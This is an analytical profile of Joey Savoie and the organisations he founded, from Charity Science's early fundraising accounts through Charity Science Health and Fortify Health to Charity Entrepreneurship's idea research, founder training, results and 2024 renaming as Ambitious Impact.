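# Joey Savoie: from Charity Science to Charity Entrepreneurship and Ambitious Impact

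## Early organizing and Charity Science

Joey Savoie is a founder of charities in the effective altruism movement. In July 2013, Savoie and two others launched a fundraising organization that later became Charity Science. Charity Science Health, which sent vaccination reminders to parents in India, followed in July 2016. Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that researches ideas for charities and trains people to start them, was founded in 2018, according to Giving What We Can's *Making it easier for great charities to exist* (2022). It has since renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM). Savoie led it until 1 December 2025, when Samantha Kagel took over as chief executive.

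Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Savoie said that almost everyone would agree with a one-sentence version of that idea. Savoie said EA is distinguished by its assumptions about ethics and evidence, and by being "closer to a question than an answer", since in theory the whole movement could switch to a new cause area. A cause area is a broad problem that donors and workers choose among, such as global poverty, animal welfare or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). Existential risk matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Savoie's early organizations worked mostly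 on global poverty and chose what to support by cost-effectiveness, the good done per unit of money spent.

100&Change's biography *Joey Savoie* describes Charity Science as a "meta-organization" that increased "counterfactual funding". Such a group is more commonly called a meta-charity, a charity that works through others, for example by raising money for them or helping to found them. A year before Savoie started, the blogger jefftk (2012) argued in *Metacharities* that if a group can turn a dollar of donations into substantially more than a dollar for effective charities, the dollar may do more good there. The difficulty is working out the group's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* gives the standard warning that "money moved", the figure fundraisers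 like to report, can include gifts that would have reached equally good charities anyway.

### Effective Fundraising and the bet on grants

It is unclear what Savoie organized before 2013. In September of that year, *Case Study*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, introduced Savoie and Xiomara ("Xio") Kikauka as two members who had recently put college on hold in Canada to work on "effective altruist start-ups". It names only one, Effective Fundraising, which was Charity Science's original name. *Introducing Effective Fundraising, a New EA Org* (2013) lists a third co-founder, Lucas Zamprogno. Its writer had just signed up as a volunteer, so it is a friendly account. By October 2014, the old website had closed and the group was working as Charity Science.

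The idea came from an argument by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. GiveWell, a research group, recommends a short list of charities based on the evidence for them. In theory, spending a dollar on fundraising for those charities does more good than donating it to them, as long as it raises more than a dollar. Charities tend to fundraise too little because donors dislike a high "overhead ratio", the share of a budget that does not go directly to the mission, so an outside group could do the work for free. Effective Fundraising began with the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League, an animal charity. It chose to raise money through grant applications because the UK Institute of Fundraising put their average return at $7 or $8 per dollar, about twice the return from courting rich donors.

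80,000 Hours liked the project, partly for what it would teach the founders, but doubted the plan to spend six months on grants. Its staff built a small model that gave Savoie and Kikauka a 50% chance of being as good as professionals, who in the model win about 5% of the grants they apply for, and a 50% chance of being unable to win any. A professional fails 47 times in a row with probability 0.95^47, or about 0.09. After 47 straight rejections, the probability that the pair could not win grants is therefore 1/(1 + 0.09), or roughly 92%. The staff's own version allowed for three levels of professional skill and also needed 47 failures for 90% confidence. Thirteen failures would be enough to push the expected return below a guaranteed threefold return. Each application takes six to twelve months to get an answer, so this is a slow way to learn whether the pair could win grants.

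Savoie and Kikauka replied that even the bottom 15% of grant writers bring in five times their salary. They also said the alternatives are harder to test than they seem, because street collecting needs licences and it takes years to see whether monthly donors stay. 80,000 Hours answered that grant writers who bring in less than that soon lose their jobs, so a survey of working grant writers is weak evidence of how two beginners would do. It also suggested hiring an experienced grant writer. The founders thought this was too risky before they had tried the work themselves, and worried that an outsider might not care about effectiveness. Neither side persuaded the other, and the founders went ahead.

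### The first year's accounts

The result favored 80,000 Hours. In its one-year review, Charity Science called the grant-writing experiment, which ran from July to December 2013, unsuccessful. The organization raised about $10,000 in total in its first six months (all donation totals here are in Canadian dollars). After about three months of planning and charity evaluation, the team turned to networking in February 2014 and events in July. It raised $45,974 in the second six months and attributed the increase mainly to a fundraising walk in September and a bigger push on birthday fundraising, in which people mark their birthdays by asking friends for donations.

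Personal appeals of this kind worked for the founders themselves. Kikauka told CauseVox's *Movers & Shakers* about fearing that asking for money would ruin friendships. Kikauka ran a campaign to test this, and the friendships survived. The campaign raised $12,000 against a goal of $10,000.

Almost all the money from the second half of the year went to two charities. $22,812 went to Evidence Action, which Charity Science promoted for its deworming work and made the beneficiary of the walk, and $20,428 went to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. GiveWell received $2,000 and SCI, another deworming charity, received $724. No animal charity appears in these half-year totals, although The Humane League had been one of the first two beneficiaries.

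The review gives a single figure for costs, about $15,000, of which about $12,000 was salaries. The team worked about 78 hours a week in total, and only this time is broken down by method: six months on grant writing, three on networking, and a month and a half on the event. The team raised $55,974 over the year, or about $3.70 for each dollar spent.

Charity Science counted a donation only if it had a tax receipt or other solid proof and was convinced that the gift came from the work of its staff or volunteers. It left out $5,875 in donations ($11,750 with matching funds) because they might have happened anyway, as well as the free Google advertising it had obtained for charities. These rules are stricter than many fundraisers would use, but Charity Science itself judged which donations it had caused, and the totals include money from matching donors, who may well have given to good charities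 regardless. If the match doubled every gift in the second half, which the review does not establish, removing the matching funds would cut the ratio to about 2.2. Savoie later wrote about a related problem, that several organizations can claim the same donation.

The low costs are more questionable than the donations. Three people worked full time for $12,000 between them, and the founders also paid some costs out of savings. When a reader asked how salaries could be so low, Charity Science explained that taking so little was in effect a way of donating everything above basic living costs. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2013 that low pay makes the fundraising ratio look better even though founders could use their time in other ways. Charity Science set its goal for the year at $50,000 because the founders thought they could have donated roughly that much by taking ordinary jobs, a strategy known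 as earning to give. Adding that amount to the $15,000 in expenses brings the year's cost to $65,000, more than the charities received. The second half of the year looks better, with $45,974 raised against $32,500 for six months of the founders' time and expenses, if costs ran evenly.

So the first year probably lost money for charity once all counterfactuals were counted, but the trend was a decent reason to continue. The founders also moved more than $50,000 that year, the level above which they had committed in April 2014 to consider expanding. They had planned to shut down if they moved less than $20,000 and to stay lean between $20,000 and $40,000.

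### Skeptics, wills and tax receipts

Charity Science next tried to consider a wider range of fundraising methods before committing to any. Working from Vancouver, it published 23 short reviews of methods, about 100 pages in all, and picked three to test: legacy fundraising (gifts in wills), niche marketing and online advertising.

Charity Science also tried niche marketing, which means pitching to one community. It followed the model of a group that raised money from poker players, but aimed its version at the skeptic movement. *Skeptics for Charity* drew about nine pledges worth between $15,500 and $22,300. The *Skeptics For Charity (SFC) Report* valued them at nothing because every pledger was already giving as an effective altruist, though an organization that reported money moved could have called them a modest success. The report gives several reasons for the poor result. Skeptics live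 on regular incomes, without the large sums that poker players sometimes win, and a pledge was a lot to ask of newcomers. The team also set up its web analytics far too late, never adjusted its advertising, and lost more time when the project leader changed. Charity Science closed the project.

The legacy plan centred on a guide to writing a will that leaves money to recommended charities. Readers warned that courts can overturn unusual bequests, especially if no lawyer has checked them. In 2013 Savoie and Kikauka had decided against legacies as a first experiment because the money can take decades to arrive. That delay also meant that early totals could not have shown whether the guide worked.

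The longest-lasting part of the work was a more routine service for Canadian donors. Many of GiveWell's recommended charities were not registered in Canada, so Canadians got no tax benefit from giving to them directly. Charity Science Outreach, the fundraising arm, took the donations, issued receipts and passed the money on. According to Rethink Charity, it passed on over CAD $600,000 in its last year. That figure is not comparable with the first year's $55,974, because it covers all donations through the service, including gifts that donors would have made without a receipt. By then the founders had moved on to Charity Science Health, and Baxter Bullock had run Outreach since early 2016. Rethink Charity, which Bullock and another former Charity Science employee founded, took over the service as RC Forward and added animal welfare and far-future charities.

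### Charity Science Health

Charity Science Health was the team's first attempt to run a program itself, a step from fundraising toward founding charities. In his November 2016 update, *Charity Science Health receives GiveWell Experimental grant and other updates*, Savoie calls text-message vaccination reminders the strongest global poverty intervention the team had found in six months of research. GiveWell (2019) names Joey and Katherine Savoie as the founders. Katriel Friedman, who later became chief executive, calls Joey Savoie a co-founder in a talk, *The benefits of starting your own charity*.

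To enroll a family in the program, someone had to find a pregnant woman or a family with a baby under a year old, and collect the mother's name, the child's name and date of birth, and the family's phone numbers. Charity Science Health then matched the birth date to India's vaccination schedule and sent two messages for each appointment, one a week before and one the day before. The theory is that parents often mean to vaccinate but lose track, and that a well-timed reminder costs very little.

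The evidence was weaker than Savoie's update implied. GiveWell's *SMS Reminders for Vaccination* (2017) describes a randomized trial in urban Guatemala in which 95.0% of families who got reminders came to the second vaccination visit, compared with 90.1% of those who didn't. At the third visit the figures were 84.4% and 80.7%. Either difference could be due to chance. The families in the trial had also already come to a first visit, and such people are more receptive to vaccination than most. Charity Science Health would need at least 50,000 phone numbers, far more than it had expected, to detect an effect of three to five percentage points.

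GiveWell funded Charity Science Health as a gamble on a possible future top charity. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) explains the first grant, $200,000 from the foundation Good Ventures. Together with $50,000 already raised, the grant covered the first year's budget. GiveWell praised the team's transparency and noted its limited experience in the field. When GiveWell made its decision, Charity Science Health estimated that it would spend about $2,000 per life saved, while GiveWell's rough figure was $5,000 to $10,000. By the time GiveWell published its reasoning, the charity had increased its estimate to $4,500. A second grant of $357,543 followed in July 2017.

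The program's main constraint was obtaining phone numbers. GiveWell's *Charity Science Health* (2017) lists five methods the team had considered, from buying lists to working through state governments, and records a target of about 100,000 numbers by July 2018. The expected cost was 25 to 50 cents per person enrolled, with a small chance of exceeding 60 cents. By March 2019 only five hospitals had agreed to enrol patients, and door-to-door surveyors recruited most participants, at 60 to 70 cents per valid entry. In the best of the surveyors' data, a phone check confirmed about 70% of entries as valid and 12% as wrong. GiveWell's 2019 account doesn't give total enrolments, so it is unclear whether the program reached 100,000.

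The randomized trial of Charity Science Health's program was delayed from late 2017 to late 2018, and then past October 2019. GiveWell ended its support in May 2019. Its last published estimate had the program at about seven times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, but GiveWell's existing top charities could absorb tens of millions of dollars at around the same rate and with far better evidence. Getting a comparable charity to the end of a trial was going to cost more than $10 million. The founders' departure to work on Charity Entrepreneurship also counted, because the earlier grants had rested partly on GiveWell's good impression of them. GiveWell recommended a final grant of $214,425 to keep Charity Science Health running until May 2020. It had twice put the chance of the organization becoming a top charity at only 15%.

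Charity Science Health's text reminders continued under Suvita, a vaccination charity that came out of Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation program in 2019. Leo's *Suvita* dates the merger of the two charities to 2020. Suvita had its own founders, Fiona Conlon and Varsha Venugopal, and had started with a different program, built on immunization ambassadors, although EA Funds' *Suvita (previously Charity Science Health)* suggests a change of name. According to GiveWell's notes from a conversation with the founders, Suvita was running both programs and seeking funding for reminders in Maharashtra. The state's health department had already shared about 20,000 birth records with Charity Science Health under Friedman, at an expected cost of 16 cents per enrollee. In April 2023 GiveWell, which had earlier dropped the idea of funding reminders, made a grant to Suvita. GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023)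 says the grant would roughly triple the charity's annual budget and go mainly toward sending messages.

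## How Charity Entrepreneurship chooses ideas and trains founders

Joey Savoie was arguing for new charities before Charity Science Health existed. In 2015, he, Kieran Greig and Katherine Savoie wrote *Why charity entrepreneurship*, which began with GiveWell's observation that several programs with strong evidence had no promising charity running them. They blamed the way charities begin, arguing that most founders start from an exciting idea or a pet theory and few donors check what their money achieves. They thought nobody else was likely to fill the gap soon, so a new charity that did could have a large counterfactual impact.

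They also worried that raising more money for GiveWell's recommended charities would achieve little if those charities already had all they could use. In 2013 GiveWell had taken the Against Malaria Foundation off its list for this reason, and Good Ventures had just given GiveDirectly $25 million.

I think the weak point in this argument is that a well-evidenced program may lack a charity because it is hard to run.

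 Charity Science Health's long search for phone numbers is an example.

### Fortify Health and the launch in 2018

Charity Entrepreneurship was first the name of a research project. According to *Introducing Charity Entrepreneurship*, Savoie's June 2018 announcement of the incubator, four full-time staff spent six months of 2016 looking for programs worth building a charity around. They found five and started Charity Science Health to run one of them. In a 2017 update, Charity Entrepreneurship said the team could not start more than one charity at a time, so it was looking for others to take up the remaining four ideas.

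The first was Brendan Eappen, who was looking at jobs in effective altruist organizations when Savoie suggested founding a charity instead of joining Charity Science Health. Eappen interviewed several possible co-founders and chose Nikita Patel, who had worked in communications at Malaria Consortium. Their charity, Fortify Health, aimed to add iron and folic acid to staple foods, which can prevent anemia and some birth defects. Savoie mentored them. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Charities* lists the seed grant as $30,000.

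In the comments on *Introducing fortify hEAlth*, a colleague of Savoie's asked whether the field had room for another charity. The founders said they did not know yet and would ask experts over the next month or so. Eappen thought the charity would most likely have almost no direct impact. GiveWell granted it $295,217 in June 2018, according to Zok, a GiveWell analyst. By July 2022, the EA Forum's *Fortify Health* listed three GiveWell grants totaling $9.5 million.

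That is a strong endorsement from a demanding funder, but the case for fortification is still contested. A commenter on the launch post later cited a study of Indian children and adolescents in which the estimated rate of anemia was 30.0% under the World Health Organization's thresholds but 10.8% under thresholds based on healthy Indian children. If the lower figure is right, far fewer people could benefit from fortification.

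Savoie used Fortify Health as the model for the incubator. The plan was to research one cause area a year, train founders over a summer, and give them seed money and weekly mentoring. The first area was animal welfare. Savoie preferred to rotate between areas because deciding which one mattered most would take longer than incubating a good charity in each, and because each area has a limited pool of possible founders.

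Savoie also compared the incubator with starting another charity directly. A new charity takes three to eight years before it can run without its founders. In that time, an incubator launching two or three charities a year would produce 6 to 24, and Savoie did not claim to be 6 to 24 times better than the people it would train. This comparison somewhat overstates the incubator's advantage, since other staff also work on it and some trainees would have founded charities anyway. Savoie acknowledged the second problem but replied that Fortify Health's founders thought they would not have started without the mentoring and money.

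Readers questioned the forecasts more closely. Savoie expected about ten people to attend, about 60% of them to start charities, and half of those charities to win either an early GiveWell grant or a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal charities. One reader thought this high compared with business incubators. Savoie answered that the estimate would have been much lower before Charity Science Health and Fortify Health both won GiveWell grants. Two cases are weak evidence for a 50% success rate, and an early grant is much easier to win than top charity status.

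The first incubation program ran in 2019. Charity Entrepreneurship began inside Charity Science. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists $265,000 to Charity Science for the first animal welfare round, which aimed to incubate three to five charities.

Karolina Sarek co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship with Savoie. An early staff page from the organization lists Savoie as director of strategy and Sarek as director of research, in charge of the research agenda and process. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Karolina Sarek* also lists Sarek as co-executive director. Foresight Institute's *Kat Woods* names Woods as a co-founder too, but Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* refers to "both founders", which implies there were only two.

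### From hundreds of ideas to a handful

For the 2020 program, the research team covered mental health, animal welfare, health and development policy, and family planning. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* describes a plan to generate around 300 ideas in each area and spend 20 minutes on each idea, with the time split equally among four methods.

Charity Entrepreneurship uses cost-effectiveness analysis to compare very different ideas, but warns that the calculations are error-prone and can fail to adjust for prior views. It also uses a weighted factor model. Researchers fix their criteria in advance, score each idea on them, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. If evidence has a weight of 0.7 and ease of execution 0.3, an idea that scores 8 on evidence and 4 on ease of execution gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted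 factor model* recommends the tool mainly because researchers ask the same questions about every idea.

Researchers also interview experts, who can give a quick overview of a field but have the usual human biases, as Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View* notes. The last method, "informed consideration", is research without a fixed procedure, meant to catch evidence that doesn't fit the other three.

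The best 10-30% of ideas then got two-hour reports, and about ten per area were to get 80-hour reports. The plan allowed roughly 3,900 hours in total, including 3,200 for the 80-hour reports. Most ideas got only 20 minutes. The work also did not always go as planned. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Health and Development Policy*, the researchers say they considered 256 ideas and meant to finish the expert interviews first, but the interviews took the longest and finished last.

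The team later put more work into the early rounds. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* gives these figures for a cause area:

| Round | Ideas left | Hours | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating ideas | 200-350 | 50 | Reading, and asking experts and organizations |
| Quick prioritization | about 60 | 190 | Two researchers rate each idea separately, for 2-12 minutes each |
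| Sorting | about 15 | 130 | Half an hour each on evidence, difficulty of execution and a cost-effectiveness model |
| Shallow investigation | 5-10 | 150 | Reports of 5-10 hours, expert interviews, a search for evidence against the idea |
| Deep dive | 2-4 | 700-900 | Full reports, choice of country, outside review, final decision |

The three middle rounds total 470 hours, compared with a planned 160 per area two years earlier. For health policy, the team wanted ideas five times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveWell's other top charities. After the final decision, researchers write a short implementation report so that founders can start work right after the program.

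Anyone who uses rough estimates to pick the best few of 300 ideas will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high. The search for contrary evidence should correct some of this, but I still expect many recommended ideas to look worse once someone tries them.

 

AIM's research methods are still changing. Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026), in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, announced a public site with AIM's research guidance. For animal charities, AIM measures benefits in suffering-adjusted days. In April 2026 it stopped prioritizing a single total and began to favor separate results for each grade of pain, because it was too unsure how much worse one grade is than another. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, objected that researchers will still trade one grade against another, and that unstated trade-offs are harder to examine.

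### Choosing, training and pairing founders

In 2021, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Most Common Reasons People Do Not Get Into the CE Program* reported several thousand applications a year for about 20 places. Most unsuccessful applicants had a weaker idea of their own, had little experience of running independent projects, did poorly on test tasks or were not flexible enough about what they would work on. The experience can be modest, such as writing a blog or running a student society. Test tasks are short, timed pieces of work, and the organization almost never admits someone who does them badly. Among the last 50 or so candidates, the decision can depend on how easily a person would fit with a co-founder.

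*Tips for people considering starting new incubators* describes a larger operation, with about 30 trainees and 10 new charities a year. It reports a correlation of about 0.7 between the vetting scores and how charities were doing two years later. Taken at face value, the scores account for about half of the variation in outcomes (0.7² = 0.49), which is very good for a selection process. But the post does not explain how the organization measured outcomes or how many charities it counted, and the correlation cannot show how rejected applicants would have done.

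The program is free and lasts two months, mostly online with two weeks in London. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* describes 42 practical projects done with partners, plus video lectures and discussion groups. Participants learn to review evidence, model cost-effectiveness, plan a pilot, hire staff and raise money. The exercises also produce material for their own charity, including a first-year plan and budget.

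The projects also let participants try out possible co-founders, and mentors help them choose. Alumni most often name this matching as the most valuable part of the program. Pairs pick from five or six recommended ideas. The choices of partner and idea affect each other because someone's best partner may suit a different idea, so some good ideas go unused.

At the end, each pair pitches to a network of donors, who commit money within a week. Over 80% of the proposed charities have received seed funding. A 2026 listing, *Incubation Program, Charity Entrepreneurship*, gives an average grant of £120,000 and a maximum of $200,000. The four charities that Charity Entrepreneurship announced in December 2025 raised $696,000 in total. Their average of $174,000 was nearly six times Fortify Health's seed grant. Participants can also get a living stipend. Terra Viva Grants Directory's *Charity Entrepreneurship*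 lists $2,000 to $10,000 a month, depending on need, for an animal welfare round with a deadline of 13 September 2026.

People who don't get a place can use Charity Entrepreneurship's handbook, *How to Launch a High-Impact Nonprofit*, which some biographies of Savoie call *How to Start a High-Impact Nonprofit*. EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* credits the second edition, from 2021, to Savoie, Patrick Stadler and Antonia Shann. The acknowledgments in the 2021 edition credit Andrew Player with most of the operations section, Ishaan Guptasarma with most of the chapters on cost-effectiveness and hiring, and Sarek with contributions to the decision-making tools. 100&Change calls Savoie one of the primary contributors but doesn't specify which chapters Savoie wrote.

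Thirteen of its 33 chapters are about making decisions, including how to use the same tools as the researchers, such as weighted criteria, experts and cost-effectiveness models. A shorter part covers choosing a career, idea, co-founder and country. The rest deals with gathering support and with law, finance and staff.

The handbook also estimates the value of founding a charity as a career. If a charity spends $500,000 a year and an employee makes it 10% more effective, that is worth about as much as donating $50,000 to it. On the same scale, the team estimated that founding a charity through the program was worth about $190,000 a year in donations to the most effective charities. That estimate comes from an internal spreadsheet made by an organization that was recruiting founders.

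### Lead paint, from research report to results

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) shows how the process works when it goes well. Ladak (2020) made the case for the idea in *Lead paint regulation*, which was part of Charity Entrepreneurship's research. Lead lowers children's IQ and reduces productivity. The international network IPEN was already campaigning against lead paint, but Ladak saw room for a new organization that could work with it.

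Charity Entrepreneurship announced lead paint regulation as a top idea in mid-August 2020, according to Wahl's *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. By October, Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty had launched LEEP with a $60,000 grant, and in November they began testing paint in Malawi. *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* reports that 75% of the brands they analyzed had paint with more than 90 parts per million of lead, the World Health Organization's recommended maximum. At the end of its first year, the charity had programs in three countries and one government's commitment to regulate lead paint, according to *Seven (more) learnings from LEEP* (Donaldson, Jack and LuciaC, 2022).

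An early LEEP model for Malawi estimated that averting the equivalent of one disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or death) would cost $14, with a 90% range of $6 to $47. This estimate assumes that 20% of children's lead poisoning comes from paint. If the share is 5%, the cost rises to $48, and if it is 35%, the cost falls to $7.

LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) has better evidence, because the charity tested the paint again. In Pakistan, the market share of brands selling oil-based lead paint for homes fell from about 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, after 20 brands changed their ingredients. In Malawi, the market share of brands using lead-based ingredients fell from 89% to 4%.

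In Malawi, brands with 48% of the market still exceed the lead limit, up from 35% in 2024, because two major manufacturers have contaminated paint. Their paint is only 10 to 100 parts per million over the limit, compared with thousands in 2021, so children's exposure has probably fallen much more than the compliance figure suggests.

LEEP estimates that the changes in the two countries will protect about 8.5 million children. That estimate is less certain than the paint test results. The tests measure lead in the paint on sale, not in children's blood, and they don't show what manufacturers would have done without LEEP.

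By the end of 2025 LEEP had paint programs in 40 countries and 43 staff, and it spent $4.9 million that year. Seven countries had adopted regulations with its support, five of them in 2025, so the legal results took years. Its latest cost-effectiveness analysis, covering the first 13 programs, estimated a cost below $5 per year of healthy life. LEEP has found small manufacturers hard to reach, and it has met its goal for the share of the lead paint market taking steps to switch away from lead only in Colombia.

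### Should the idea come before the founder?

LEEP's founders did well with an idea that researchers had picked for them, but one case is too few to tell how often that happens. The method can also leave ideas without founders. Williamson and Farestvedt (2025), in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders*, report that AIM had hoped to launch three animal charities in its previous animal round but launched one. Two animal-focused participants left without founding anything. AIM offered two of the unused ideas again for February 2026. Williamson and Farestvedt blame a shortage of strong applicants, and would rather leave a place empty than fill it with someone they doubt.

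In the comments, Jeffrey Kursonis, who has mentored social entrepreneurs, blamed the method. Kursonis argued that people are motivated by their own ideas, and that researchers in a room in the UK can't foresee what will work on the ground. Kursonis said AIM should accept more people and let them choose from a running list of 20 or 30 ideas, or bring their own. Toby Tremlett replied that careful research is a better guide than a founder's interests, and that much of AIM's expected impact comes from that research. Tremlett cited Andrés of the Shrimp Welfare Project, who had never imagined running a shrimp charity before hearing the arguments in the program. Tremlett also thought willingness to take up an unfamiliar idea was a good test of a founder.

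In 2018, Savoie estimated that about half of the charities founded on researched ideas would reach the GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators standard, compared with roughly one in ten or one in twenty of those founded on other ideas. If so, the research makes success five to ten times as likely. But he made these guesses before the first program had run.

The organization's later experience supports Kursonis less than it first seems to. *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* calls founders the strongest predictor of a charity's success and says the top 20% of them typically produce most of the impact. But every idea in the program has already survived months of research. When all the ideas are good, founders will explain most of the remaining differences in success, even if a bad idea would have made any of them fail. The same post argues that a charity's strengths multiply,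 so a great pair of founders with a great idea can still fail in the wrong country. It also describes how Fortify Health turned down an easier program with government backing because flour fortification was more cost-effective. In that case, both the researchers' choice of idea and the founders' judgment mattered.

AIM has never completely excluded founders with their own ideas. As of 2021, about two of the 20 people admitted each year brought their own idea, after making the case for it in one page. Charity Entrepreneurship concluded that this route was about ten times harder, but that can't be determined without knowing how many applicants tried it. AIM now accepts ideas from its own research, trusted collaborators and applicants, and judges them all by the same criteria. *Want to start a philanthropic organization* invites experienced people to bring their own ideas to a 2026 round on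 founding philanthropic organizations, a field AIM has explored less.

A fair test would compare founders with similar vetting scores, some working on their own ideas and some on AIM's. With only about two such founders a year, collecting enough cases would have taken a long time.

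## Results, the renaming as Ambitious Impact, and Savoie's departure as CEO

Because there are so few of those founders to study, the best evidence on the method is the record of all the charities it produced. *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (Zarosa and Ambitious Impact, 2023) counted 23 in the first four years. By February 2024 there were 31. The next round launched nine, compared with the usual five, and donors gave them over $1 million, according to Charity Entrepreneurship. By August 2025 AIM advertised a total of "50+" in *Ambitious Impact's Quick takes* (2025). It launched four more that December, so the total is at least 54. Coefficient Giving's interview with Kagel, *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), still gave the total as "over 50" in July 2026.

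### Money, reach and closures

Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities* reports that these charities have raised about $68 million. Lenz, an automated fact-checking site, quotes a February 2026 statement that AIM had paid out $3.6 million in seed grants. That is nearly $19 raised per dollar of seed money, so later funders evidently thought well of the charities. But many of those funders would otherwise have given the money to other charities. In September 2025 Savoie also said that some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere, so part of the $68 million reflects AIM's reputation. A few charities probably account for much of the total. Fortify Health's GiveWell grants, $9.5 million by July 2022, would be about 14% of it, assuming AIM includes them.

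The number of people reached is harder to interpret. AIM's total is 75 million. Its fundraising page also says LEEP should protect 46.6 million children from lead paint, and that FEM (Family Empowerment Media), which broadcasts radio dramas about family planning in Nigeria, has reached about 35 million listeners. Those two figures alone add up to almost 82 million, so AIM must have calculated its total by different rules or at an earlier date. Their sum wouldn't mean much anyway, because one is a projection and the other includes everyone who heard a drama, whether or not it changed anything for them. The usual figure for animals, 1 billion, is also hard to interpret, because it counts a small improvement on a farm the same as a large one.

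Kagel told Coefficient Giving that about 25% of the charities shut down within two years. The fundraising page gives a figure of around 20%. With 54 charities, those rates would mean 11 to 14 closures, though the newest charities are less than two years old. In one question, the interviewer describes the 50-odd charities as "still active", which is hard to reconcile with either rate. Neither rate covers mergers, such as the one between Suvita and Charity Science Health.

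Kagel thinks the closure rate could be higher. AIM makes risky bets and expects a few big successes to make up for the rest, so it wants a charity that misses its targets to close and free its money and staff for something better. In Kagel's view, "the real failures are when orgs have middling impact for too long". Because a closure can be a good result for AIM, the closure rate is a poor guide to how well the program works.

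AIM sorts failures by cause. In an idea failure, the program would not be cost-effective even if a team ran it perfectly. Kagel's example is the Maternal Health Initiative, which worked on care after childbirth. Plenty of research supported the idea, but the studies had tracked the wrong outcomes, which became clear only when the charity collected its own data. In an execution failure, the idea is sound but the team gets poor results, often because the co-founders fall out. AIM now tries to provoke more conflict between possible co-founders early in the training, to see whether they can resolve it.

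The distinction is useful but hard to apply. A charity that closes after a year of quarrels has usually not tested its idea, and AIM has some reason to blame the founders instead of its own research. The Maternal Health Initiative is a relatively clear case because it had field data.

AIM has pointed out that closing charities early also carries a risk. In May 2026 it began to classify ideas by how much of the model is already proven. A charity copying a proven program can hit milestones quickly, but one exploring a new field may need two to five years to find anything that works. Judging both after two years would mean closing some exploratory charities too soon.

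Savoie said in September 2025 that about a third of the charities become leaders in their field, compared with about one in ten started by other founders in the movement. That is well below Savoie's 2018 forecast of half, though "leading the field" is a vaguer test than the one used in 2018. A third would still be an excellent rate. One reader of the 2023 progress report had already called its success rates implausibly good and wanted an outside organization to evaluate the charities comprehensively.

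### What outside evaluators add

AIM measures a charity by its counterfactual impact per unit of cost. Staff estimate how many people or animals it helped and by how much, then divide by the cost, which includes what the charity's money and staff could have achieved elsewhere. Each charity's own annual report is one of the main sources of data, so outside checks matter a great deal.

GiveWell's grants are the strongest of these checks, because GiveWell builds its own models and uses them to direct its donors' money. Besides funding Fortify Health and Suvita, it has given nearly $2 million to Ansh, which AIM incubated in 2023. Ansh trains and equips hospital nurses in India to help parents hold premature babies skin to skin, known as kangaroo care. According to Kagel, this cuts deaths by around 30% compared with standard incubators. Ansh now treats over 1,600 babies a month. AIM says GiveWell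 rates Ansh at 13 times GiveWell's own cost-effectiveness benchmark. Kagel estimates that Ansh saved 150 lives in its first year, but the fundraising page says over 100.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has estimated that LEEP protects a child for $1.66 and that FEM is 22 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Rethink Priorities thought FEM might do even better. These estimates are for AIM's best performers, and the fundraising page likewise presents its range of 20 to 30 times cash transfers as applying to the best performers.

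AIM has not always been so careful. The February 2026 statement that Lenz quotes says estimates for many of the charities reach 20 to 60 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. In 2019 GiveWell thought its top charities were about seven times as cost-effective as cash, which would make AIM's 140 to 420 times as cost-effective as cash. The lower range is much more believable, and outside evaluators made the estimates behind it.

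The checks on animal charities are less independent. AIM lists Animal Charity Evaluators among its charities' supporters, but that evaluator's reviews use suffering-adjusted days, a measure AIM created. If the measure is wrong, both organizations can make the same mistake. Giving What We Can's *AIM* also names EA Funds among the grantmakers that have recognized the charities, and AIM's co-founder, Sarek, chairs EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund.

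None of these judgments covers the whole portfolio. Evaluators mostly look at charities that are already doing well, so their estimates can't show what the average AIM charity achieves, or whether the successes justify the cost of the failures and of AIM itself. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* links to no annual review after 2021-22 and no budget after 2023-24, which makes it harder for outsiders to weigh the successes against those costs.

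AIM measures benefits to people in disability-adjusted life years, which also leave out possible harms to animals. The title of one EA Forum post asks whether AIM has incubated eight organizations that do harm by increasing factory farming. The usual argument is that people who live longer or earn more eat more meat. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how much animals matter compared with people, which is very uncertain.

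### The new name in 2024

Savoie and Sarek announced the new name in February 2024, in the organization's *Ambitious Impact (AIM)*. By then the organization had several programs not directly related to founding charities, so it wanted one name for all its programs. The incubation program kept the name Charity Entrepreneurship, along with its own website and newsletter, and the two expected it to keep getting most of the resources.

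They thought that helping people into other careers was the most plausible way to double AIM's impact. Few people are suited to founding a charity, and hundreds of talented applicants each year did not quite fit. They also expected that the number of new charities would soon depend on how the rest of philanthropy worked, which more research or outreach by AIM could not change. Every charity AIM launches needs money from donors, and a program for grantmakers could bring in more.

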